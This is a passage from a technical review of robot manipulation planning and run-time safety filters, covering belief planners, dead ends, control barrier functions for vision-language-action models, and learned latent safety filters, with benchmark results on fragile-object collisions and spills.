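A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, such as "80% stable, 20% top-heavy". A planner that works with beliefs can compare acting now with looking first. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) describes one such planner, TAMPURA. An engineer lists the possible effects of each action, and the planner estimates their probabilities by simulating the actions that might help it reach its goal. In one example, picking up an object may leave it in the gripper, break it, do both or do neither.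 The odds depend on whether the robot believes the object is glass, which gives it a reason to inspect the object before grasping it.

Most earlier planners of this type assumed each action had one outcome and replanned when something else happened. Curtis and colleagues compared this shortcut with planning that uses full probabilities in simulated tasks, with 20 runs per method. The scores are average rewards, with later successes counting for less.

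| Task | Full probabilities | One outcome per action, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Stack objects with uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.65, 0.70 |
| Find and pick up a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| Hit a puck with unknown friction into a goal | 0.52 | 0.29, 0.24 |

The shortcut did just as well at stacking, where the robot could recover from most failures, but much worse with the puck, which the robot may not get a second chance to hit. A reinforcement learning method scored 0.47 on the puck, so the advantage there is over the shortcut, not every alternative. None of the tasks measured breakage.

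More recent planners mostly deal with other unknowns. In one run of *TAMPAgent* (2026), a mobile robot had to fetch an apple half hidden behind a toy penguin. The planner didn't accept a grasp until the robot had moved the penguin and located the apple with its depth camera. *FIRMGrasp* (2026) chooses grasps for a robot hand by their average safety margin over the worst friction values. This helps protect the object in the hand but not objects beside it.

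*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) presents a more general method that replaces the cost of each step with that step's tail average. The rest of the planner stays unchanged, so any existing belief planner can use it. According to the paper, this may underestimate the risk of a whole motion when the costs of its steps are strongly correlated. Such correlation could easily occur on the shelf, where one wrong friction value would make every push in a plan too hard.

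There is little evidence so far that tail averages lead to better choices than ordinary ones. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests on nine simulated tasks, a planner that ranked plans by the tail average succeeded in 58.1% of attempts, and one that used the ordinary average over all sampled futures succeeded in 60.0%. Their full planner, which also used the ordinary average but could branch on what it observed, succeeded in 66.8%. These tests counted only whether the robot reached its goal, so they couldn't show whether the tail average would have protected bystander objects.

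### Dead ends

Robots often deal with uncertainty by trying again. In *Collision-inclusive Manipulation Planning for Occluded Object Grasping via Compliant Robot Motions* (2024), Ren, Wang and colleagues had a robot work its fingers into the gap between tightly packed books, starting from a slightly different position each time until it got a grip. They point out that repetition works because a failed attempt barely changes the scene. *Planning and Resilient Execution of Policies For Manipulation in Contact* (2017) makes this condition explicit by marking an outcome as reversible only if the robot can return to the previous state and repeat the action.

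A *dead end* is a state from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, for example because the mug has fallen behind the shelf. The standard theory of planning towards a goal under uncertainty looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of getting there, and assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. In a dead end the cost of reaching the goal is infinite, so any policy that might enter one has an infinite expected cost, and the usual algorithms don't converge. Holladay (2024), in *Leveraging Mechanics for Multi-step Robotic Manipulation Planning*, reviews several ways around this:

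- If the robot can avoid every dead end from where it starts, the planner considers only policies that do.
- If it can't, the planner can charge a finite penalty for entering one.
- It can also ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the goal.
- It can maximise that probability first and then choose the cheapest of the policies that achieve it.

As with w, someone has to set the finite penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues set it to the length of the episode. In their ice example, the path across takes 10 steps but the agent falls through half the time, and a detour takes 20. With a limit of 50 steps, a fall counts as 50 steps, so the path over the ice averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 and the planner takes the detour. With a limit of 25 steps, the path over the ice would average 17.5 and the planner would cross it, although the fall is just as irreversible.

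A broken wine glass isn't normally a dead end, because the arm can still deliver the mug. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal would therefore choose the direct reach, which delivers the mug 95% of the time but breaks the glass one time in ten. Redefining the goal as "mug delivered and glass intact" wouldn't be enough, because under that goal a broken glass is no worse than an undelivered mug. At least 85 of 100 direct reaches would meet it, compared with at most 85 of 100 detours. A planner that maximised the glass's chance of survival before considering the mug would stop.

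### Staying out of danger zones

Holladay's planner, GUARD, treats contact with a fragile object as a dead end by definition. The task is to move a block to a goal area with quick shoves, whose results vary a great deal. The method has four steps:

1. From recorded shoves on a real robot, it outlines the region in which the block ends up in a given share ρ of cases.
2. It marks as zone 0 every position from which the block can't reach the goal. This includes positions off the table and positions in contact with an object that the designer has declared untouchable, such as a glass vase.
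3. It marks as zone 1 every further position from which each available shove might end in zone 0, and can repeat this for zone 2 and beyond.
4. It plans only with shoves whose whole region of outcomes avoids these zones, carries out the first one, looks again and replans.

If the regions covered every possible outcome and the planner computed all the zones, the block could never reach a dead end. With ρ at 99%, a plan of 20 shoves would have a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of staying safe, if we pessimistically assume that every outcome outside a region is a disaster. Holladay acknowledges that the regions came from few recordings and were quite unreliable.

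Holladay tested two versions of GUARD in simulation, one that builds its map of possible shoves in advance and one that starts over after every shove. Each entry is the number of successes in ten runs.

| Scene | Map in advance: with zones, without | Fresh search: with zones, without |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of a table | 10, 7 | 8, 0 |
| Narrow corridor ending at the table's edge | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Wall covered in glass | 9, 1 | 10, 0 |

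The robot ended up with no available action because of the block's position in 15 of the 60 runs without danger zones and in none of the 60 runs with them. The benefit was largest with the glass wall, but the planner knew exactly where the wall stood and that it was off limits. GUARD handles uncertainty about where a shove will send the block, but not about which objects are fragile.

### When caution stops the robot

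In the corridor, the zones did not increase the number of successes, but the guarded planner more often failed because it found no path it classified as safe or ran out of its allotted steps. Computing the zones also lengthened preparation, from about 15 seconds to over two minutes in the glass-wall scene.

The worst-case rule is the most prone to excess caution. With w at 10, the detour is worth 0.75 and the robot takes it. If the designer adds a third kind of glass to the list as a precaution, one so delicate that even the detour breaks it 9% of the time, the detour's worst case becomes 0.85 − 10 × 0.09 = −0.05. The robot then leaves the mug on the shelf, however rare such glasses are. A list meant to cover every conceivable glass will almost certainly include one this delicate.

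King observed a milder form of the problem with a planner that accepted a push only if it didn't make the objects' positions less certain. Its plans were more robust, but it took longer and ran out of time more often. A cautious plan can also fail because it is harder to carry out. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to push a block past a pit. Their planner, which accounted for the risk, succeeded in 13.5% of attempts, while one that ignored the pit and pushed straight across succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route was longer than the risk-aware planner could look ahead, so the robot rarely completed it.

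One remedy is to vary the level of caution. *DiffCVaR* (2026), on robots moving among other moving objects, notes that methods with a fixed risk tolerance can become too conservative in dense surroundings, and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the tolerance to the situation. Holladay suggests starting with a very high ρ and many danger zones, then relaxing both until the planner finds a plan. As with graded penalties, the designer would still need to set a risk limit above which the robot stops, because on a crowded shelf even the safest plan might break the glass a third of the time.

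## Correcting the robot's motion at run time

A planner can check a whole motion before the arm moves, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) issues only a short burst of actions at a time, so there is no complete plan to check. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA train such a model to be more careful but don't check its actions afterwards. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action while the robot works and changes it only when it would lead to harm. The model doesn't need retraining, so an engineer can add a filter to a model that somebody else trained.

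### A speed limit near the glass

Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in an overview titled *Control Barrier Functions*. It is a margin h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In the kitchen, h could be the gap between the gripper and the wine glass. The filter enforces the rule

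ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink no faster than α(h), so the arm has to slow down as it gets closer. To count as a control barrier function, h must leave the robot at least one action that obeys the rule in every state.

Ames and colleagues give the central theorem that a robot stays safe if it starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule. If a small error carries the robot over the boundary, the margin h becomes negative and the rule requires it to grow, which drives the robot back.

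Usually many actions obey the rule, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the action the robot carries out. For most robot models, ḣ depends linearly on u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

AEGIS, a filter for vision-language-action models (VLAs), uses α(h) = 10h, which limits the gripper's approach speed in metres per second to 10 times its distance from the obstacle in metres. A full command along one axis moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. At a gap of 5 centimetres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so the filter does nothing. It starts to act when the gap falls below 2 centimetres, where the limit is 0.2. If the gap to a glass is 1 centimetre and the policy commands 0.2 metres per second towards the glass and 0.1 upwards, the filter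 halves the speed towards the glass and leaves the upward speed unchanged. At 20 actions per second, each action can at most halve the gap, so in theory the gripper never touches the glass.

However, the filter does not plan a path, so nothing in its optimisation makes the arm back out and take the detour. If the mug is directly behind the glass and the policy keeps commanding motion straight ahead, the nearest permitted action is to creep forward and then stop.

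### From a camera image to a corrected motion

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present AEGIS in *VLSA*, had to get h from camera images, because a VLA has no list of where objects are. Their system works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, reads the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector that finds objects from a written description draws boxes in the image, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest confidence.
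3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into points in space. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which may be errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. It encloses these points in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
5. Before each action, it measures the gap between the ellipsoids and solves the optimisation above.

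AEGIS measures the gap between the gripper and the obstacle by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and rotating the plane to maximize its distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid. Correcting the motion takes about 0.36 milliseconds, under 2% of the robot's cycle time.

Ellipsoids are easy to compute with but fit most kitchen objects loosely. The smallest one around a square carton 7 centimetres wide bulges about 2.5 centimetres beyond the middle of each side. The extra space gives some accidental protection but also closes gaps that the arm could have used. The gripper's ellipsoid measures 12 by 24 by 22 centimetres, so the filter might prevent the robot from grasping a mug right beside the wine glass. Discarding the outermost points may instead make the ellipsoid around a tall glass too short, because those points are likely to be on the rim and the foot.

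### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles such as milk cartons and wine bottles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the arm's path. This gives 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each, or 1,600 in total. An episode continues after a collision.

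The policy was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The team tested it once with the gripper able to move but not rotate, and once with it able to do both.

| | Without filter | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation only** | | |
| Episodes without collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Long tasks completed | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| **Translation and rotation** | | |
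| Episodes without collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The filter made the robot safer and, on average, better at its tasks, except on long tasks (those with two or more stages) when the gripper could also rotate. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target.

SafeLIBERO counts very slight disturbances as collisions. According to Agarwal (2026), who extended AEGIS in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, the released code records a collision when the obstacle's displacements along the three axes add up to more than a millimetre. It tracks only the designated obstacle, so knocking over something else doesn't count. Agarwal found that obstacles moved a median of 148 millimetres without a filter and 32 millimetres in the collisions that remained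 with an extended filter. A wine glass would usually survive a 3-centimetre slide unless it stood near the edge of the shelf, so the filter may prevent breakage better than the collision rate suggests.

### Why a guaranteed filter still allows collisions

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet with rotation it collided in 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the vision-language model identifies the right object and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. It shows only that these ellipsoids will not overlap, so it doesn't cover a second obstacle, the forearm or an object in the gripper.

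A modest error in the glass's estimated position can prevent the filter from slowing the arm in time. If the cameras place the near side of the glass 3 centimetres too far back, the filter still calculates a 3-centimetre gap when the gripper touches the glass. The filter only starts slowing the arm at 2 centimetres, so the arm hits the glass at the full 0.2 metres per second. With an error of 1 centimetre, the arm would hit the glass at 0.1 metres per second.

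Errors of this size are common. Agarwal found that the centre of the fitted ellipsoid was typically off by 21 millimetres. But many errors do little harm because they are sideways or away from the arm's path, and the bulge of the ellipsoid absorbs others. When the ellipsoid was deliberately moved by 25 millimetres, 92% of the reduction in collisions remained, and when it was moved by 50 millimetres, 73% remained.

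Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) offer a formal remedy in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. If the engineer knows that the position error never exceeds ε, the filter can tighten its rule to allow for the worst case. For a gripper heading straight at a flat surface with AEGIS's settings, their condition reduces to

ḣ ≥ −10(h − ε)

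which treats the surface as if it were ε closer. With ε at 3 centimetres, the filter would start slowing the arm at an estimated gap of 5 centimetres and stop it at 3. The difficulty is finding a reliable ε. *X-Safe* (2026), which describes another filter for robot arms, enlarged its obstacle by only 2 millimetres to cover the calibration error of its camera. A margin large enough for AEGIS's typical error would close many of the gaps on a crowded shelf. Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway, not on an arm.

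Agarwal's results suggest that perception errors explain only some of the remaining collisions, although Hu and colleagues consider them the main cause. With a filter that guarded only the gripper, the robot collided in 31.3% of episodes when a camera located the obstacle and in 21.9% when the simulator supplied its exact position and shape. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well, with five ellipsoids instead of one, reduced these rates to 25.2% and 14.4%. The elbow and upper arm remained unguarded, and the filter only approximated how each link would move with the gripper.

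Perception errors can also make a filter protect the wrong object. This happened with Agarwal's filter in 6 of 624 episodes with a moving obstacle, when the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name. Such an error hardly affects the average, but it leaves the wine glass unprotected.

AEGIS locates an obstacle only once, at the start of the episode, so the position can also become out of date if the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared a filter that never updated the obstacle's position with one that updated it at every step. The average collision rate was 71% without updates and 27% with them. With still obstacles, the updating filter did slightly worse, at 27% compared with 21%, though the non-updating filter had exact information from the simulator.

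The updating filter treats everything except the target as an obstacle, so it must identify which object the robot is reaching for. Park and colleagues get this from one small part of the VLA's network that reliably responds to the object the arm is approaching. If the signal is unclear, the filter protects every object, including the mug.

Sometimes the robot has no permitted action, for example when someone pushes the glass against the arm. Park and colleagues stop the robot in that case, while Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action.

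### Protecting the whole arm and the mug

After the robot grasps the mug, the mug can hit the glass on the way out. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) address this risk in *VLPSA* with a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it holds.

They divide the workspace into small cubes and mark the occupied ones, instead of enclosing one named obstacle in an ellipsoid. They then compute h by solving Poisson's equation, with h fixed at zero on every surface. Like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose surfaces are all kept at zero degrees, h is positive in open space and falls smoothly towards each surface. The filter applies the barrier rule to hundreds of points spread over the arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object. *WBAG* (2026) also adds the grasped object to the protected shape.

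Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO under the same conditions. They used stricter collision detection and gave AEGIS the name of the correct obstacle.

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

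The full filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, mostly because it protected the held object, but it completed fewer tasks. The two filters did equally well at completing tasks without a collision. In the other episodes, AEGIS more often finished the task after hitting something, while the full filter more often left it unfinished.

Which filter is better depends on how heavily a collision counts against a completed task, as it does with a damage penalty. If a completed task adds 1 to the score and an episode with a collision subtracts w, the full filter scores higher once w exceeds about 0.7. This favours the full filter for an owner who would give up at least one mug to avoid hitting the wine glass.

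Some of the remaining collisions came from obstacles that no camera captured or from objects that slipped in the gripper. Others happened because the simulator's contact shapes extend beyond the visible objects, so the arm could make contact where the filter detected no obstacle.

Evidence from real robots is limited. Hu et al. and Wilkinson et al. demonstrate their filters on Franka arms but report no success rates. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with a filter and 16 without on a small SO-101 arm. A bottle or box was in the arm's way, and a person moved it by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

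### Pushed into unfamiliar positions

A VLA learns from demonstrations and is reliable mainly in situations that resemble them. When a filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the next camera image may be *out of distribution*, or unlike the data the VLA was trained on. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data. The VLA then behaved erratically and failed to return to the target.

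The obstacle itself can have the same effect. *X-Safe* reports a test on a real xArm7 with a policy that had learned pick-and-place without obstacles. When the researchers put a cylinder in its usual path and left the filter off, the policy completed only 52% of attempts and hit the cylinder or the table in every attempt. With the filter on, the remaining failures happened near the cylinder, where the policy pushed forward and the filter's backup controller pushed back, so the arm moved back and forth without getting past.

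The policy receives no signal when the filter changes its commands. It issues several actions at once, and Agarwal notes that it can't take a correction into account until it produces the next batch. Wilkinson and colleagues saw robot arms keep trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked them from touching.

These deviations can build up more over longer tasks, which could explain why success on those tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% when AEGIS could also rotate the gripper. But the fall may not be typical. Wilkinson and colleagues also allowed rotation in their tests, though they defined success slightly differently, and found that AEGIS raised success on the long tasks from 39.5% to 45.0%.

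### Guiding the policy while it generates actions

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) try to avoid this conflict in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. The policy, again π0.5, uses *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and refines them over ten rounds into a sequence of ten actions. English and colleagues correct the whole sequence during this refinement, whereas AEGIS corrects the finished actions one at a time.

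After each round, their method adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each action. It then checks the predicted margins B against a step-by-step version of the barrier rule:

B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}

B_j is the distance to the obstacle after action j, minus a safety distance of 1 centimetre. With γ at 0.9, each action may use at most 90% of the remaining margin. If the sequence breaks the rule, the method finds the smallest change to all ten actions that repairs it. The policy starts its next round of refinement from the corrected sequence, so it can adapt the rest of the motion to the change.

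Ten actions cover half a second at 20 actions per second, or 10 centimetres of travel at 0.2 metres per second. The method can therefore react to the wine glass much earlier than AEGIS, which reacts only when the gap is down to 2 centimetres. It can also spread a correction over all ten actions. If only the last predicted position is 1 centimetre too close, the smallest correction shifts each action by 1 millimetre.

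On SafeLIBERO, the guided policy avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of its tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The abstract reports relative improvements of 6.3% and 19.8%, which correspond to differences of 4.9 and 13.5 percentage points. On the long tasks, where correcting the policy from within should help most, the guided policy succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS.

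The comparison favors the new method in two ways. The simulator gave it the obstacles' positions, whereas AEGIS had to find them with cameras, and that alone could account for 5 points in collisions. It also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped most episodes after 300 steps, but the guided policy averaged 342 steps on one group of those tasks, so its limit must have been higher. The figures for AEGIS match those its developers published for translation only, which suggests that English and colleagues did not rerun it under their own conditions. Their idea is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from it.

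The method protects only the gripper from collisions and represents each obstacle as a sphere. On one task with the obstacle near the target, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS, perhaps because the simple shapes left too little room for the gripper.

### Rules that depend on what the objects are

All these filters only keep shapes apart. A robot that carries a full cup of water 20 centimetres above a laptop satisfies every one of them. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, derive further rules from what the objects are. Their robot first builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers questions about each object in the scene and the one the robot is holding. The answers lead to three kinds of rule:

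- *position*: the robot must not carry water above the laptop
- *caution*: it must approach the laptop slowly while holding water
- *tilt*: it must keep the cup upright

The system turns a position rule into an ordinary barrier function. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth, box-like shape around the original and copied points. The gripper must stay outside that shape, although most of it is empty air. To make the arm move more cautiously, the system changes α. In one demonstration, it replaced h² with h²/4, so at any given margin the arm may approach only a quarter as fast.

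Brunke and colleagues add the tilt rule to the optimisation as a penalty rather than a strict limit, because a strict limit could leave the robot without any permitted action. The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover water spilled by tilting the cup.

They tested the filter on a real Franka arm that people steered by remote control, with 40 runs for each version. The figures are the average share of time the robot broke a rule in the scene with a laptop and books.

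| Held object | No filter | Collision rules only | With rules from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |

The filter had no violations in the other scenes either. However, the researchers counted violations of rules the system itself had generated, so the results show that the filter enforces its rules but don't show whether those rules are the right ones.

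A separate test compared the language model's rules with a list of more than 50 correct ones. When the model answered one question at a time, it found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. When it had to produce all the rules at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. The errors in the better version were mostly unnecessary rules, which restrict the robot but are safer than missing rules that could let it damage a laptop. But the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the model may do worse in a new kitchen.

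The filter can also improve demonstrations, much as the live health bars did in OopsieVerse. In a small study, people who steered the arm with the filter on completed 132 bottle transports per hour and broke no rules. Without it, they completed 120 and broke a rule 5% of the time.

A language model could probably add a rule against carrying a heavy pan above the wine glass. But each rule has to be expressed as one of 12 spatial relationships, a caution setting or a tilt limit. Harm that doesn't fit these forms, such as a bag tearing while the robot drags it, is harder to write as a formula for h. This is one reason some researchers build filters on learned world models instead.

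## Learned predictors of damage and where they fail

Distance rules work best for objects that the robot must never touch. If the robot may touch an object but not knock it over, distance can't separate safe contact from unsafe contact, because the gap between the gripper and the object is zero for both a gentle nudge and a hard shove. An engineer could write the rule in terms of tilt instead. A wine glass with a foot 7 centimetres across and a centre of mass 10 centimetres up topples once it leans past about 19 degrees, so the margin could be 19 degrees minus the current tilt. But wine in the bowl would raise the centre of mass and lower the limit, and a glass that leans by 12 degrees and is still swinging outwards may already be certain to fall. Spills are even harder to write a rule for, because the formula would have to track the liquid.

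Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, observe that people easily recognise such failures in a camera image once they have happened, but that it is much harder to describe how a robot gets into them. In one of their examples, a robot pulls a mug out of a cupboard so fast that other dishes fall and break. In another, a robot yanks up an open bag of sweets by its closed end. After the yank, the sweets will spill whatever the robot does next, although none has left the bag yet. Their *latent safety filter* learns from recordings both what a failure looks like and when it has become unavoidable.

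### How a latent safety filter works

The filter relies on a *world model*, a learned network that predicts what the robot's sensors will show after a sequence of actions. The network compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next z from the current one and an action. Building and using the filter takes four steps:

1. The researchers record the robot doing the task well, doing it badly and moving at random, and train the world model on the recordings.
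2. They label the images that show a failure. A small classifier ℓ(z) learns to give safe images a positive score and failures a negative one. This score replaces the hand-written margin.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates the safety value, the worst margin still ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. It also produces a backup policy that tries to keep this value high.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the policy's proposed action. If the safety value there is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action.

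The safety value follows the same formula as ShieldVLA's, except that the next state comes from the world model. The robot therefore breaks nothing more while it learns the value, because it practices only in predicted futures. Predictions become less accurate as they get longer, so in their simplest test Nakamura and colleagues started each predicted sequence from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps.

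### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The first test used a simulated car, for which the researchers could compute exactly which starting points allowed it to avoid a collision. The latent filter kept the car safe in 240 of 250 trials from such points. A version that received the car's exact position instead of images kept it safe in 246.

In a second test, similar to reaching for a mug between two glasses, a simulated arm had to lift a green block with a red block close on either side. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but not topple them. The reward used for the arm's policy already included a penalty for toppling. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that estimates the risk of a violation and overrides any action whose risk exceeds a set limit. Each version ran 50 times.

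| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk-based filter was extremely sensitive to its limit. The latent filter prevented nearly half of the topplings without leaving any task unfinished, but blocks still toppled in one in five runs. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when they were lying flat.

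A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random motion, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers trained a deliberately careless policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations in which they had secretly sealed the opening. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a careful policy, which lost a single Skittle in one of 15 lifts both with and without it.

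The team then replayed a motion known to cause a spill and changed the scene. The filter still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery and whose sweets weigh a different amount. With one of them, the filter began overriding the motion before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the part of the network that processes images represents all the bags similarly, while the part that predicts motion has only learned how a Skittles bag moves. A filter trained on sturdy tumblers could fail in the same way with a crystal glass.

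### Predictions that jump from danger to safety

An unfamiliar situation can make the filter too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the car reached it and then appeared somewhere safe in the next predicted image. The safety value is the worst margin in the predicted future, and this future contained no failure.

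In this example, the predicted state looks familiar but the step that led to it isn't in the training data, so checking the state alone isn't enough. In a test where every failure lay outside the training data, a detector that examined only states recognised 56% of unsafe states. The method Seo and colleagues recommend, which examines the state and the action together, recognised 95%.

Their method trains several extra networks, five for the robot arm, to predict the next latent state, and measures how much they disagree:

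u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If all five networks give the glass an even chance of falling, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the uncertainty comes from chance. If three are sure the glass will stand and two are sure it will fall, each prediction has no spread but their average does, so u is positive. In that case the networks disagree because they haven't seen enough data.

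The filter treats too much disagreement as a failure in its own right. It replaces the margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the image shows a failure or if u exceeds the limit ε. The backup policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

The limit comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold using data held back from training. It ensures that recordings like the training data rarely exceed the limit, which controls false alarms. It does not guarantee that an unfamiliar step will exceed the limit, because there are no examples of such steps to calibrate on. Raising the limit by 0.3 in the car test increased the share of unsafe states that the filter missed from 5% to 57%.

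They then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, so that the top block settled on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Done safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Disagreement counts as failure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
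| All uncertainty counts as failure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting disagreement as failure removed a third of the remaining failures, but the filter overrode the policy five times as often and left 8% of the tasks unfinished. The paper credits this version with the lowest failure rate, although the version that didn't separate chance from ignorance failed slightly less often, mainly because it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

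Another version learned only from successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous. It failed in 28% of runs, slightly fewer than the ordinary latent filter. That is encouraging for wine glasses, because this version can be trained without breaking 150 of them. But using failures and disagreement together gave the best result.

Seo and colleagues tested both filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 motions that had made the tower collapse. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one. Its training set included 90 collapses, but these covered only a few of the many ways a tower can fall. The researchers acknowledge that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations, where the networks agree and nothing triggers the filter.

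### Hazards that the camera can't see

A world model can also lack information that more data of the same kind would not supply. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a Franka arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with a colour camera alone, and succeeded in all 20 with an added infrared camera.

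A standard accuracy check would have given little warning. A simple classifier that read the colour images told safe from overheated wax with 87% accuracy, compared with 97% for infrared. Most images showed safe wax, however, so a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". Kim and colleagues propose measuring the *mutual information* between the image X and the safety label Y:

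I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Seeing the colour image removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about the label, and seeing the infrared image removed an estimated 80%. To calculate these percentages, an engineer needs correct labels from another source, so somebody must already suspect that temperature matters.

The colour-camera filter usually overrode the policy before the wax overheated, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. The filter's world model had not learned that lifting the pan helps. Of its test predictions, 15% were false alarms of overheating, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. One of the colour-camera model's false alarms was for a pan that the robot was lifting.

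The researchers largely fixed this without putting an infrared camera on the finished robot. They trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't measure the temperature directly, so it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures, which would leave food undercooked in a kitchen.

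In their other experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the motions that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then used those 50 spills to set the highest predicted risk each filter would accept, aiming to let through about 12% of the motions that would cause a spill. The limit was 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. In new trials, both let the robot spill from a full bottle 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of the pours and the one with touch allowed 60%. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as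 the other by making it reject most harmless motions. A robot that can't see whether the mug behind the glass is full of coffee would also have to either risk a spill or reject harmless motions.

### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

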